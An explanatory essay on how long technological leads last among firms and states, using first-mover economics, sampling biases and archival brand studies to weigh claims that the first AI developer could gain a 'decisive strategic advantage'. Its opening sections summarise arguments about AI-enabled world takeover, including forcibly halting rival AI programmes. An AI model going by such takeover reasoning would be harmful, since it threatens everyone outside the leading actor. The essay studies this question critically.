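# How long technological leads last among firms and states

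## What counts as a technological lead and how its length is measured

A technological lead is the time between one actor, usually a firm or a state, gaining a capability and its nearest rival gaining an equivalent one. The United States first tested a fission bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so the American lead lasted about four years. Economists and marketing scholars study leads among firms, mostly to find out whether it pays to be first with a new product. Historians and political scientists study them among states, where the capability is often a weapon.

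Several American AI companies say they are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and some writers expect whoever succeeds first to gain lasting power over everyone else. The leader would have to stay ahead long enough to use its lead. How long leads have lasted in other technologies is evidence of how likely that is.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the usual term for this kind of power, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 5 he asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to gain such an advantage, which he defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A firm with 90% of a market does not meet this definition, and neither does a state with the world's best air force.

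Later definitions keep the idea but word it differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take it to mean that whoever controls the AI can use it to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. (They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the actor can not only get its preferred outcomes but also "sustain that position indefinitely". Many people who make the claim avoid Bostrom's phrase. In an analysis of the debate for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, speaks of "robust military superiority" and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both as the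 same idea.

In *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that nothing could make up for falling behind in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites writers with a similar view, who hold that the first state, or even non-state actor, to reach superintelligence could take over the world.

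*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way the leader could turn being first into domination, which is to use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force, leaving nobody to catch up. The lead must be long enough for the leader to reach the necessary capability, decide to use it and stop the other programmes before a rival has something good enough to resist with. If stopping them takes a year and the nearest rival is six months behind, the plan fails, even if the leader's technology is impressive.

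Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that losing the AI race is much less frightening if AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner cannot dominate the losers and the losers may catch up in time. One of the four assumptions they list behind the case for racing to AGI is that sole control of AGI provides such an advantage, and they question that assumption. But a small initial lead in capable AI might compound into a much larger one, which *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions as one reason to expect a large American lead.

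Mateusz distinguishes a theoretical claim from a practical one. The theoretical claim is that someone could in principle build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The practical claim is that the United States can get such an AI in the present situation, and soon enough to justify the investment. Past leads are almost irrelevant to the theoretical claim, since no earlier technology was a superintelligence, but they are relevant to the practical claim because it depends partly on how far behind the competition is likely to be.

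### Four measures of being ahead

Studies of leads measure different things, and this alone often makes their numbers look contradictory. A hypothetical firm, for example, starts selling a new kind of battery in 2000. In 2002 its battery holds twice the charge of the next best product. In 2003 a competitor releases an equivalent battery. The firm remains the top seller until a rival overtakes it in 2011, and it is still in business today with 5% of the market.

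| Measure | What it counts | The invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first rival | How long until someone else has an equivalent | 3 years |
| Tenure in first place | How long until someone else overtakes | 11 years |
| Survival of the pioneer | Whether the first firm is still there | Yes |
| Size of the gap | How much better the leader is at a given moment | Twice the charge, in 2002 |

The length of a lead depends on how it is measured. In the strict sense, a technological lead is the time until the first rival matches the leader. Tenure, the time a firm stays in first place, can be much longer. A firm whose competitors match each of its new models within two months can hold first place for ten years if it always releases the next model first, without ever being more than two months ahead. For claims about domination, the two months matter more than the ten years, because a new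 model gives the leader something nobody else has only until a rival matches it.

Survival is the weakest of the four as evidence of power. The battery firm counts as a survivor with 5% of its market.

The size of the gap is the hardest measure to compare across cases, because it is expressed in terms specific to the technology, such as range, speed, market share or a test score. It can also change differently from the gap in time. If two trains leave the same station ten minutes apart and accelerate identically, the distance between them grows as they gather speed, yet the second train passes every signal ten minutes after the first. The lead is widening in kilometres but constant in minutes, so nobody can check a claim that a company or a country is "pulling away" without knowing the unit.

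A large technological gap also does not guarantee control over the other side. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the much stronger party failed to get the political outcome it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. The island is a weaker example than the wars because, as Mateusz partly concedes, industrial states have little to gain there and have never tried to subdue it with their full strength. It does support the narrower claim that a large lead does not guarantee that a state can impose its will by means it finds morally acceptable.

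### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something happens, or how long it lasts, across a whole class of cases. If 1 in 20 restaurants in a town lasts ten years, then 1 in 20 is the starting estimate of the chance that a friend's new restaurant there will last that long, before considering details such as the quality of its food.

The research group AI Impacts reasons this way about a related question in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It first asks how often any technology makes a sudden large jump, without using any particular knowledge of AGI, and finds that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare. It then considers the arguments that AGI is different, which it calls uncompelling, "but not decisively so". The same two steps work for leads: find out how long they have usually lasted, then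 ask what about AI might make its leads longer or shorter. Bostrom's argument that the speed of AI progress decides the matter belongs to the second step.

Estimating how long leads last first requires a reference class, the set of cases to count. Nuclear weapons, disposable nappies and search engines have all had leaders, and it isn't obvious which of them a lead in AI most resembles. A narrow class, such as weapons races between superpowers, looks closer to what people fear, but it has so few cases that one unusual race can shift the average a lot. Consumer products offer hundreds of cases, but most have little to do with military power. There is no rule for choosing a class, so the best one can do is to state which class an estimate comes from and check whether several classes give similar estimates.

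### Why samples mislead

Even with a sensible class, the cases that are easiest to find tend to be the wrong ones.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group only by its surviving members. A survey taken twenty years after a product's invention will miss a pioneer that failed and closed, and the managers of a firm that entered second and prospered may sincerely believe that it was first. Both effects make pioneers look more successful than they were, so the marketing scholars Golder and Tellis searched archival records for pioneers that had disappeared.

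Length-biased sampling is less familiar, and it distorts estimates even when the records are complete. Masuda and Porter (2020), in *The Waiting-Time Paradox*, explain it with a bus stop. In each hour, six buses come after a gap of 4 minutes and three come after a gap of 12 minutes. Only a third of the gaps are long, but they cover 36 of the 60 minutes, so a passenger who arrives at a random moment has a 60% chance of arriving during a long gap.

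One very long lead can raise the mean length well above the median. In an invented example, an industry sees five successive leads over sixty years, lasting 2, 3, 5, 5 and 45 years. The median lead is 5 years, while the mean is 60/5, or 12 years.

Now suppose that someone picks a random date in those sixty years and asks how long the lead then in progress lasted from beginning to end. The chance of hitting a given lead is its share of the sixty years: 2 in 60 for the shortest and 45 in 60 for the longest. To get the expected length, multiply each lead by its chance and add up:

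(2² + 3² + 5² + 5² + 45²) / 60 = 2088 / 60 = 34.8 years

That is about 35 years, almost three times the mean and seven times the median, from the same five leads. The general rule, which follows from a formula in Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size bias for one and all*, is that the expected length at a random date equals the mean of the squared lengths divided by the mean length. Another way to write it is

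expected length at a random date = mean + variance / mean

In the example the variance is 273.6, and 12 + 273.6/12 gives 34.8 again. If every lead lasted exactly 12 years, the variance would be zero and sampling at a random date would give the correct average. The error grows as leads become more unequal in length, and technological leads are probably very unequal.

This is why lists of today's leaders make leads look durable. If sixty industries had the invented mix of leads and stood at random points in their histories, about 45 of them would be partway through a 45-year lead on any given day, even though only one in five leads that begin lasts that long. Anyone who listed the leaders that day would conclude that leads usually last for decades.

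Current leads are also hard to measure because nobody knows yet when they will end. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. Suppose that the 45-year lead came last and that the records stop ten years into it. A researcher who excludes it as incomplete gets a mean of 3.75 years from the other four. One who treats it as if it ended when the records stop gets a mean of 5 years. Both are far below the true mean of 12. The proper treatment is to enter it as "at least ten years" and use methods that can handle such entries. The median is more reliable in this example, since it is still 5 years when the unfinished lead is counted as ten.

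Unfinished leads lower the estimate and length-biased sampling raises it, but the two errors need not cancel. On a random date in the invented industry, the lead in progress is on average 17.4 years old, half its average full length of 34.8 years. Counting only the years already elapsed would therefore still overestimate the true mean. The sound way to collect the data is to identify leads as they begin, including those of firms that soon failed, and follow each one until it ends.

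### A question from 2019

Few people who argue about AI have had data of that kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, went looking for some in 2019. His *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* had argued that if AI makes history run like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 and 0.3 years over the rest of the world should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He conceded that no country got that far ahead in the Industrial Revolution itself, when several leading nations always kept one another in check. His argument therefore depended heavily on how common leads of that length are.

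A user of an online forum asked how often a company or research project is three or more years ahead of its nearest competitor, excluding niche technologies in which nobody else wants to compete. He wrote that solid statistics would be best, but the replies gave single examples. One person named Google, arguing that even a rival with an unlimited budget would need more than three years to copy its search engine. Another named Xerox PARC, where researchers had personal computers on their desks in the 1970s, and which lost its lead once manufacturers mass-produced such machines. A third named a branch of computational topology in which, he said, a handful of people had been ahead for more than ten years.

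These examples show that three-year leads exist, but not how common they are, because nobody in the thread counted the projects whose rivals were close behind, and the leaders that come to mind easily are likely to be those that have led for a long time. One commenter also argued that it is often hard to tell a project far ahead of its competitors from one that has gone off on a tangent. His example was NASA, which could be called fifty years ahead in sending people to the Moon, even though hardly anyone else was trying for most of that time.

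In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo described leads of 0.3 to 3 years as "reasonably common today". He thought there was a reasonable chance that an AI project could keep one for a few years, though he called that "a messy question".

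## Why leads last and why they erode

Economists explain how long leads last by what keeps rivals from catching up and what helps them do it. Most of this theory concerns firms that were the first to sell a new kind of product. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, business schools and consultants in the 1970s and early 1980s taught that being first was the way to win. In 1988, the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery asked how being first could help a firm win and identified three mechanisms: proprietary technology, pre-emption of scarce assets, and the costs customers face in switching supplier. They added network effects in 1998. In their 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they advise suspicion when someone claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism.

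### What keeps a leader ahead

**Proprietary technology** protects a leader as long as rivals can't learn to do the same thing. A firm can patent its invention or keep it secret. It can also move down a learning curve, meaning its costs fall as it gains experience. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time a firm's total past output doubles. A leader that has made 8 million units is three doublings ahead of a follower that has made 1 million, so its unit cost is about half the follower's (0.8³ = 0.51). If each firm then makes another 8 million units, the totals are 16 million and 9 million, and the leader's unit cost is 83% of the follower's. The learning advantage shrinks unless the leader keeps outselling its rival.

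Proprietary technology stops protecting a lead when knowledge leaks through employees who change jobs, published research, customers who talk, and reverse engineering. Lieberman found in 1989 that followers were able to enter 39 chemical industries late, despite strong learning effects, because the production methods had spread. Proprietary technology also fails as protection when technology improves quickly, because a rival can skip the leader's version and build the next one. Patents seem to matter less than one might expect. Levin and colleagues found in a 1984 study, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, that patents were important in fewer industries than learning and lead time were.

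**Pre-emption** means taking something scarce before others arrive, such as a mineral deposit, a good shop location or a place in customers' minds. Later entrants must then pay more or accept something worse, unless they can find a substitute. Pre-emption can also fail because, as Lieberman and Montgomery (1998) point out in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, early entrants choose under uncertainty and may acquire resources that lose their value as the market develops. Lieberman concludes in a 2010 encyclopedia entry, *first mover advantage*, that pre-emption "seldom confers a large advantage in practice". A place in customers' minds may be an exception. A study of discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, found that the pioneer kept an advantage even though the chains' stores were much alike.

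**Switching costs** are what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as staff training, compatible software or frequent-flyer points. A customer who would lose 150 dollars by switching stays with the pioneer until a rival's product is worth over 150 dollars more to them. Switching costs don't affect first-time buyers. In a market that doubles every year, half of this year's customers are new, so switching costs protect the pioneer much less than in a mature market.

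**Network effects** exist when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In a 2004 study of 45 office products and consumer durables, Srinivasan and colleagues found that pioneers in markets with network effects survived for less time on average, even though a pioneer's first users make its product more attractive to later ones. Network effects were more favourable for large pioneers and for those with radical or technologically intense products.

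Compatibility partly explains why some leads last and others erode. Wang and colleagues found in 2010 that stronger network effects help pioneers survive when a product works with earlier generations but not with competitors' products of the same generation. The pioneer can then draw on existing users without sharing them with its rivals. When competing products work with each other but not with the previous generation, stronger network effects reduce the pioneer's survival advantage. The American broadcaster CBS introduced a colour television system that failed largely because people couldn't watch existing black-and-white programmes on it. Colour television spread only with a compatible system from RCA.

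Switching costs and network effects can keep a firm in first place for years after a rival has an equally good product, so they extend its market leadership but not its technological lead. Only secrecy, patents, faster learning and control of a necessary input can stop the rival from having that product at all. A firm that dominates a market because its customers are locked in is therefore poor evidence that a leader can keep a capability to itself.

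### What helps rivals catch up

Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, list four disadvantages of going first, each of which is an advantage for whoever comes later.

Free-riding is the simplest way a lead erodes. The pioneer pays to invent the product, explain it to customers and build the infrastructure it needs, and the follower gets some of that for nothing. The follower gains more when more of the pioneer's knowledge leaks out and when it can copy what it sees quickly. It can't take first place by free-riding if the pioneer's methods stay hidden or if the pioneer's head start lets it scale up before anyone follows.

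The follower also learns from the pioneer's successes and mistakes. At the beginning nobody knows which technical approach will work best or what customers will want, so the pioneer has to guess. In many industries this process ends in a dominant design, a form of the product that meets most customers' needs at fairly low cost and that nearly all producers adopt. A firm that enters just as the dominant design emerges avoids much of the costly experimentation. *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) cites research by Christensen and colleagues in which firms that entered during the three years before the dominant design had higher survival rates. But a firm that waits runs the risk that the pioneer guesses correctly and secures the market first.

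Even a pioneer that nobody copies can lose its lead to a different technology. American Viscose, a rayon producer, failed to see that polyester could replace rayon. Transitron made semiconductors from germanium and paid too little attention to silicon. Such threats are hard to notice because the new technology often develops while sales of the old one are still growing. The danger is smaller when the leader's skills also apply to the new technology. Samsung entered successive generations of memory chips before its rivals, earned high profits while it had few competitors, and reinvested the money in the next generation.

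Finally, leaders may see a change coming and still respond slowly. They own factories built for the old product, their organisations have adapted to it, and a new product would take sales from the one they already sell. Economists call this last reason the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 million dollars a year from its product and would earn 100 million if it alone had an improved version. Its gain from innovating is 40 million. A newcomer with the improved version would compete with the old product and earn 50 million, but all of that would be gain, so the newcomer has more reason to innovate.

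This argument is weaker if the monopolist is certain that a newcomer will otherwise introduce the product and that competition would then cut its own profit to 20 million. Its gain from acting first is then 80 million, which gives it more reason to innovate than the newcomer has. Gilbert and Newbery showed that under complete certainty a monopolist would still innovate before its rivals, and Reinganum showed that under uncertainty it may make less effort than they do (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993, *Leapfrogging in International Competition*). A leader is therefore less likely to be complacent if it can foresee a rival's entry.

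A firm can face forces that prolong its lead and forces that erode it at the same time. Fosfuri and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Boulding and Christen tested three possible sources of lower long-run costs for pioneers (experience, pre-empting inputs and pre-empting the best market position) and three of higher costs (imitation by rivals, older equipment and a focus on demand). They found support for five of the six among both consumer and industrial businesses, and for the other, pre-empting the best market position, only among consumer goods.

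### When ability explains both moving first and winning

A pioneer may succeed because it was first, or because it was a capable firm that would have succeeded anyway. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the presumed cause, here the timing of entry, depends on other things that also affect the result.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. An industry has 50 capable firms, which have a 60% chance of surviving, and 50 weak firms, which have a 20% chance. When a firm enters doesn't affect its chance of surviving, but 40 of the capable firms enter early and only 10 of the weak ones do.

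| | Capable firms | Weak firms | Expected survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early entrants | 40 | 10 | 24 + 2 = 26 | 52% |
| Late entrants | 10 | 40 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 28% |

Early entrants survive almost twice as often, although entering early did nothing for them.

Early entrants to American television manufacturing may have lasted partly because they were already good at making electronics. Klepper and Simons found that firms with experience making radios survived longer than newcomers, and that the larger and more experienced entrants came in earlier and dominated the industry throughout its history.

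The bias can also make pioneering look worse than it is, because the pioneers may be weaker firms than those that wait. Many management writers advise large established firms to enter second, while a start-up without a factory or a sales network often has little choice but to go first. A proper test would compare a pioneer's results with what the same firm would have achieved had it waited, which is roughly what Cirik and Makadok proposed in 2023. Researchers can't observe that alternative directly, so they have to estimate it from similar firms.

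Endogeneity also affects claims about power. If a country leads in one technology after another because it has more scientists and money, its long record doesn't show that each early lead helped it win the next. Its advantage would come from those resources, and a rival that matched them could catch up.

### The pace of change

Suarez and Lanzolla (2007) argue in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* that the speed at which technology and markets change determines whether the mechanisms that protect pioneers can work. Their framework covers the four combinations of slow or fast technological change with slow or fast market change.

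| | Market changes slowly | Market changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | Best chance of a lasting advantage | A lasting advantage is possible for a pioneer with large resources |
| **Technology changes quickly** | Little chance of an early advantage, and a lasting one needs very deep pockets | Perhaps a brief advantage, rarely a lasting one |

When technology changes slowly, what the pioneer has learned stays useful and later entrants struggle to offer anything much better, but rapid change makes the pioneer's knowledge and equipment outdated. A fast-growing market can also erode the lead, because the pioneer may lack the factories and distribution to serve all the new customers, leaving some to competitors.

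Zawya (2005) gives examples of these combinations. William Henry Hoover sold the first commercial upright vacuum cleaner of its type in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. Both the product and the market changed slowly, which gave his company time to build its position. Sony's Walkman, launched in 1979, used mature technology and kept the same basic design for a decade, but sales reached about 40 million units in less than ten years. Sony still had close to 48% of the market after ten years. Netscape, an early seller of web browsers, faced rapid change in both technology and demand and soon lost to Microsoft.

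These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because whoever chose them already knew who had won. Lieberman and Montgomery also note that "slow" and "fast" are loosely defined, so when a pioneer fails, it is easy to decide afterward that its market must have been fast.

Better evidence comes from studies that follow a whole industry. Giarratana and Fosfuri found no first-mover advantage in security software, where both technology and demand changed fast. In a 2016 study of European mobile phone operators by Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, described in UCLA Anderson Review, pioneers of second-generation mobile technology lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lanzolla helped create the theory, so this was not an independent test, but the result could have contradicted it.

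### Leapfrogging between countries

Brezis and colleagues offer a model in which a leading country's success makes it vulnerable to the next major technology. The Dutch lost their economic leadership to Britain, and Britain lost its own to the United States and Germany. These shifts conflict with many growth models in use when the paper was written, which implied that a country ahead in manufacturing gains more experience than its rivals and so moves further ahead.

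The model has two countries, called Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers. Both countries produce food and manufactured goods. Their workers are equally productive at growing food, and that productivity doesn't change. In manufacturing, firms learn from production, so productivity rises with the total a country has made so far, but each further unit adds less than the one before. This knowledge spreads to other firms in the same country through personal contact and the movement of workers, but it doesn't cross the border.

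Britain begins with a large lead in manufacturing. All its workers make manufactured goods and all American workers grow food. If consumers spend a share μ of their income on manufactured goods, British workers together earn μ and American workers earn 1 − μ. Since the two workforces are the same size,

British wage / American wage = μ / (1 − μ)

If μ is 60%, British wages are 1.5 times American wages. As long as British manufacturing is more than 1.5 times as productive, American firms can't compete despite their lower wages. Because Britain keeps learning and America doesn't, the productivity gap widens. If technology changed only in this gradual way, Britain would lead forever.

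Then somebody invents a new manufacturing technology. It would be better than the old one if a country had equal experience with both, but nobody has any experience with it yet. Suppose a British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology, an American makes 5, and either would make 8 with the new one. If the American daily wage is 1, the labour cost of a unit is as follows.

| | British firm (wage 1.5) | American firm (wage 1) |
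|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 1.5 / 10 = 0.150 | 1 / 5 = 0.200 |
| New technology | 1.5 / 8 = 0.188 | 1 / 8 = 0.125 |

A British firm that switched would raise its costs from 0.150 to 0.188, so it stays with the old technology. An American firm that adopts the new one can undercut it at 0.125. Experience is what keeps the British from switching, and low wages are what allow the Americans to enter. In general, American firms can enter while British firms decline to switch if

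(1 − μ) / μ < initial productivity of new technology / British productivity with old technology < 1

With μ at 60%, the new technology must start out at between two-thirds and 100% of the productivity of the old British methods. Here it starts at 80%.

American manufacturing now begins to grow, and British wages fall from 1.5 to 1.25 times American wages. American productivity rises faster because the Americans are at the steep beginning of a new learning curve, while the British are near the flat end of an old one. If American productivity grows 2.5% a year faster, it will overtake British productivity after about nine years. Britain then starts to produce food as well. If America gets far enough ahead, Britain ends up producing only food, and the two countries have changed places. Another new technology could later reverse their positions again.

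British firms have a rational reason to delay adopting the new technology. An early adopter would bear the higher costs itself, while its British competitors learned from its experience. Every firm does better by waiting for the others, so the knowledge never builds up. The paper acknowledges that a government could change this by paying firms to switch, but the model doesn't include such payments.

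Leapfrogging requires four conditions. The difference in wages must be large, the new technology must look worse to experienced producers at first, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new technology must eventually be much more productive. If experience with the old technology is still useful, the leader may carry its skills over, as Samsung did.

The historical evidence in the paper is only suggestive. Dutch income per person fell from 440 dollars in 1700 to 400 in 1820, while British income per person rose from 288 to 454 (in 1970 US prices). This fits the story of a rich trading nation that saw little reason to take up cotton spinning, but the case helped inspire the model, so it can't also count as a test of it. The paper also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which did not happen.

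### Predictions about the length of leads

None of these theories gives a number of years, but they do predict different patterns, which later evidence can support or contradict.

| Theory | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary technology | Leads last longest where rivals find copying slow and difficult | Leads are no longer in industries that keep secrets well |
| Switching costs and network effects | Firms stay in first place after rivals have matched their products | Leaders fall as soon as someone matches them |
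| Free-riding and dominant designs | Many pioneers fail early, and firms that enter somewhat later last longer | The very first entrants usually last longest |
| Endogeneity | The advantage of early entry shrinks when researchers compare equally capable firms | Early entrants do just as well in such comparisons |
| Suarez and Lanzolla | Leads are short where technology changes quickly | Leads last equally long at any pace of change |
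| Leapfrogging | Countries lead for long periods and lose to a lower-wage rival after a major new technology | Leaders usually adopt such technologies first and stay ahead |

The theories also differ on whether a lead becomes safer with age. If leaders learn faster because they lead, or gain users because they already have users, the chance of being overtaken in any given year should fall as the lead gets older. If inertia and high wages build up over time, that chance should eventually rise.

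It is hard to check whether leads strengthen themselves, because the rate at which leaders are overtaken can fall even when no lead becomes safer. Imagine 100 leaders, half of them weak, with a 50% chance of losing first place each year, and half strong, with a 10% chance. In the first year, 30% of them are overtaken. Most of those are weak, so the strong make up more of the remaining leaders. The rate then falls to about 24% in the second year and 19% in the third, although each remaining leader's own risk is unchanged.

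## Market pioneers in surveys of survivors and in archival records

By the late 1980s, most studies of entry order suggested that a pioneer's advantages usually outweigh those of its followers. The evidence came mainly from two business databases, PIMS and ASSESSOR, and from a trade magazine's list of old brands that still led their markets. Failed firms were missing from all three. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used records written while the markets were new and found that the pioneers in them had done much worse.

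### Two databases of surviving businesses

PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies) is a database in which companies report on their own business units. An employee of each business classifies it as a pioneer, an early follower (which entered while the market was still growing) or a late entrant (which entered once the market was established). *First-Mover Advantages from Pioneering New Markets* (Robinson, Kalyanaram and Urban, 1994) gives the average market shares of businesses in mature markets.

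| | Consumer goods (371 businesses) | Industrial goods (1,209 businesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | 29% | 29% |
| Early followers | 17% | 21% |
| Late entrants | 12% | 15% |

More than 80% of the consumer-goods pioneers had been in their market for at least 20 years, so the advantage seemed to last for decades. According to *First to Market, First to Fail?*, a later article by Tellis and Golder in MIT Sloan Management Review, more than 70% of the market leaders in PIMS were pioneers. But order of entry explained only 18% of the variation in market share among consumer businesses and 9% among industrial ones.

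ASSESSOR covers packaged consumer goods, such as chewing gum, freeze-dried coffee and furniture polish. In *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands* (1986), Glen Urban and three co-workers fitted a statistical model to 82 brands in 24 product categories and then checked its predictions on 47 brands in 12 more. If advertising and the appeal of the products are equal, the nth brand to enter gets roughly 1/√n of the pioneer's share. The model's exact estimates are 71% for the second brand, 58% for the third and 51% for the fourth. In a market with four brands this gives

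pioneer's share = 1 / (1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.51) = 1 / 2.80 = 36%

To catch up through advertising alone, a second brand would have to outspend the pioneer 3.4 to 1 for as long as the two competed. Urban's team knew of no category in their data in which the pioneer had failed.

Both databases contain only survivors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seemed, even though different people built them by different methods. The ASSESSOR researchers took the earliest surviving brand in their data as the pioneer. If the real pioneer had failed, they counted the next surviving brand in its place, which explains why they found no failed pioneers.

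Both databases also rely on one person in each firm to know the history of the market, which may have begun decades before that person was hired. In PIMS, respondents report whether their business was "one of the pioneers in first developing such products or services", and those at 52% of businesses said it was, including competitors in the same market. Robinson and colleagues reply that counting several firms as pioneers adds random error, which should make the measured advantage smaller, but this is true only if the errors are random. Suppose a market's pioneer has closed and four followers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. If respondents at the two largest remember their firms as pioneers, the average pioneer's share in the survey will be 35%, although the real pioneer's share is zero.

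The pioneer advantage in the PIMS data also depends on which other variables the analysis includes. Golder and Tellis point out that when Robinson and Fornell added product quality, price, advertising and the number of competitors to their analysis of consumer goods, the direct effect of pioneering became slightly negative, but not statistically significant. But if going first helps a firm build a better product or a wider range, controlling for those things removes part of the benefit the analysis is meant to measure.

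### The leading brands of 1923

In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* compared the leading brands in 25 product categories with those of 1923. Nineteen of the 1923 leaders, including Coca-Cola, Wrigley and Campbell's, were still first, and the other six were in the top five. Scholars often cited this as evidence of pioneer advantage, although a brand that led in 1923 was not necessarily the pioneer. Gillette, one of the nineteen, entered the safety razor market 27 years after the Star brand.

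A bigger problem with the list was that *Advertising Age* had picked its 25 categories from a set of 100. Golder later traced the list to a 1923 book by two New York University professors, George Hotchkiss and Richard Franken. In 1920 and 1921 they had asked 1,024 college students to write down the first brand that came to mind in each of the 100 categories. Golder looked up the 1997 leaders for the full set, leaving out a few categories that no longer mattered. NYU Stern's *What History Teaches Us about the Endurance of Brands* gives his results.

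| Later position of the 1923 leader | *Advertising Age* selection, 1983 | Full set, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 23% |
| Second to fifth | 24% | 26% |
| Below fifth | 0% | 23% |
| Failed | 0% | 28% |

The extra years explain little of the difference. If leaders lose first place at a steady rate, 23% remaining after 74 years corresponds to about 30% after 60 (0.23^(60/74) = 0.30), still far below 76%. Part of the difference may come from a change of measure, since Hotchkiss and Franken recorded which brand students thought of first and Golder recorded market share. Some brands may have been well known in 1923 without selling the most. Among 19 familiar categories in which a single brand had dominated the students' answers, 42% of the old leaders were still first.

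Leads lasted longest in products that hardly changed. In food and drink, 39% of the leaders of 1923 still led in 1997, while in clothing none did. Across all durable goods, 16% of leaders kept first place and 42% failed, compared with 29% and 16% for non-durable goods. This fits the theory that rapid change shortens leads, though the turnover in clothing was probably due more to fashion than to technology.

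Typewriters are an example of how a change in technology can end a company's lead. Underwood led the market in 1923 and had about the same revenue as IBM in 1937. It paid high dividends and invested little in new products, while IBM introduced the first successful electric typewriter in 1935 and later moved into computers. Underwood spent 12 million dollars trying to move into computers too, but gave up after 18 months. By 1957 IBM's revenue was about 15 times Underwood's.

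Golder, Julie Irwin and Debanjan Mitra later studied how long brands stay in first place. For *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (2013), they identified the leaders in 125 categories at seven dates between 1921 and 2010. The time it took half of the leaders to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the kind of product, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary, *Key elements of long term market leadership*. Leads were shorter in recent decades, and a brand that lost first place very rarely got it back.

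These tenures can be long even when the yearly risk is far from negligible. Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb* reports that 95% of leading brands keep first place from one year to the next. If that chance were the same for every brand and every year, half of the leaders would be gone after

ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) = 13.5 years

For half of them to last 52 years, the yearly figure would have to be 98.7%. A difference of less than four percentage points a year separates a 13-year half-life from a 52-year one, so a leader's prospects for the coming year are a poor guide to its prospects over the next few decades.

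### Golder and Tellis in the archives

Golder and Tellis relied on publications written while each market was developing, rather than on surveys. They took usable information from 450 articles in 25 periodicals and from 125 books, preferred neutral observers to company statements, and looked for a second source wherever they could. To show why the date of a source matters, they cite *Financial World*, which in the 1960s described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Most people today would guess that those descriptions referred to McDonald's.

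They distinguish three roles that people often confuse. An inventor develops patents or important technologies for a new product, a product pioneer builds the first working model, and a market pioneer is the first to sell it. For mainframe computers, the product pioneer was the University of Pennsylvania, which built ENIAC, and the market pioneer was Remington-Rand, which sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

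Many years can pass between a working model and the first sale. Golder and Tellis date Raytheon's microwave oven to 1946 and the first market entry, by Amana, to 1966. They measure success from market entry, so their results leave out any technological lead a firm had before it began to sell.

The study began with 17 categories of consumer goods for which good records existed, such as dishwashers, video recorders and disposable nappies. The pioneers did so badly that Golder and Tellis drew two more samples to check the result, one of 12 categories from the *Advertising Age* list and one of seven categories with a famous pioneer, such as copiers and instant photography. They also looked at 14 older categories, including flour, soap and paint, where nobody can identify the first seller. The main statistics leave out these 14 and cover the other 36 of the 50 categories.

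| Sample | Categories | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers' mean share | Pioneers still leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 17 | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| *Advertising Age* list | 12 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Famous pioneers | 7 | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| All | 36 | 47% | 10% | 11% |

Even in the seven categories with famous pioneers, the first firm to sell the product still led in only two, telephones and cola. Polaroid, for example, entered instant photography in 1947, 83 years after the Dubroni camera, and Sony's personal stereo came nine years after Panasonic's.

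The four pioneers that still led their markets were Bell in telephones, Coca-Cola in cola, RCA in colour television and Crisco in vegetable shortening. Golder and Tellis think only Crisco clearly succeeded because it was first. Bell dominated its market only after a patent settlement in which it agreed to pay Western Union 20% of its revenue for 17 years. Early Coca-Cola contained cocaine, which may have contributed as much to repeat sales as being first did. Even Crisco may not have led continuously, since *Advertising Age* ranked it second in 1983.

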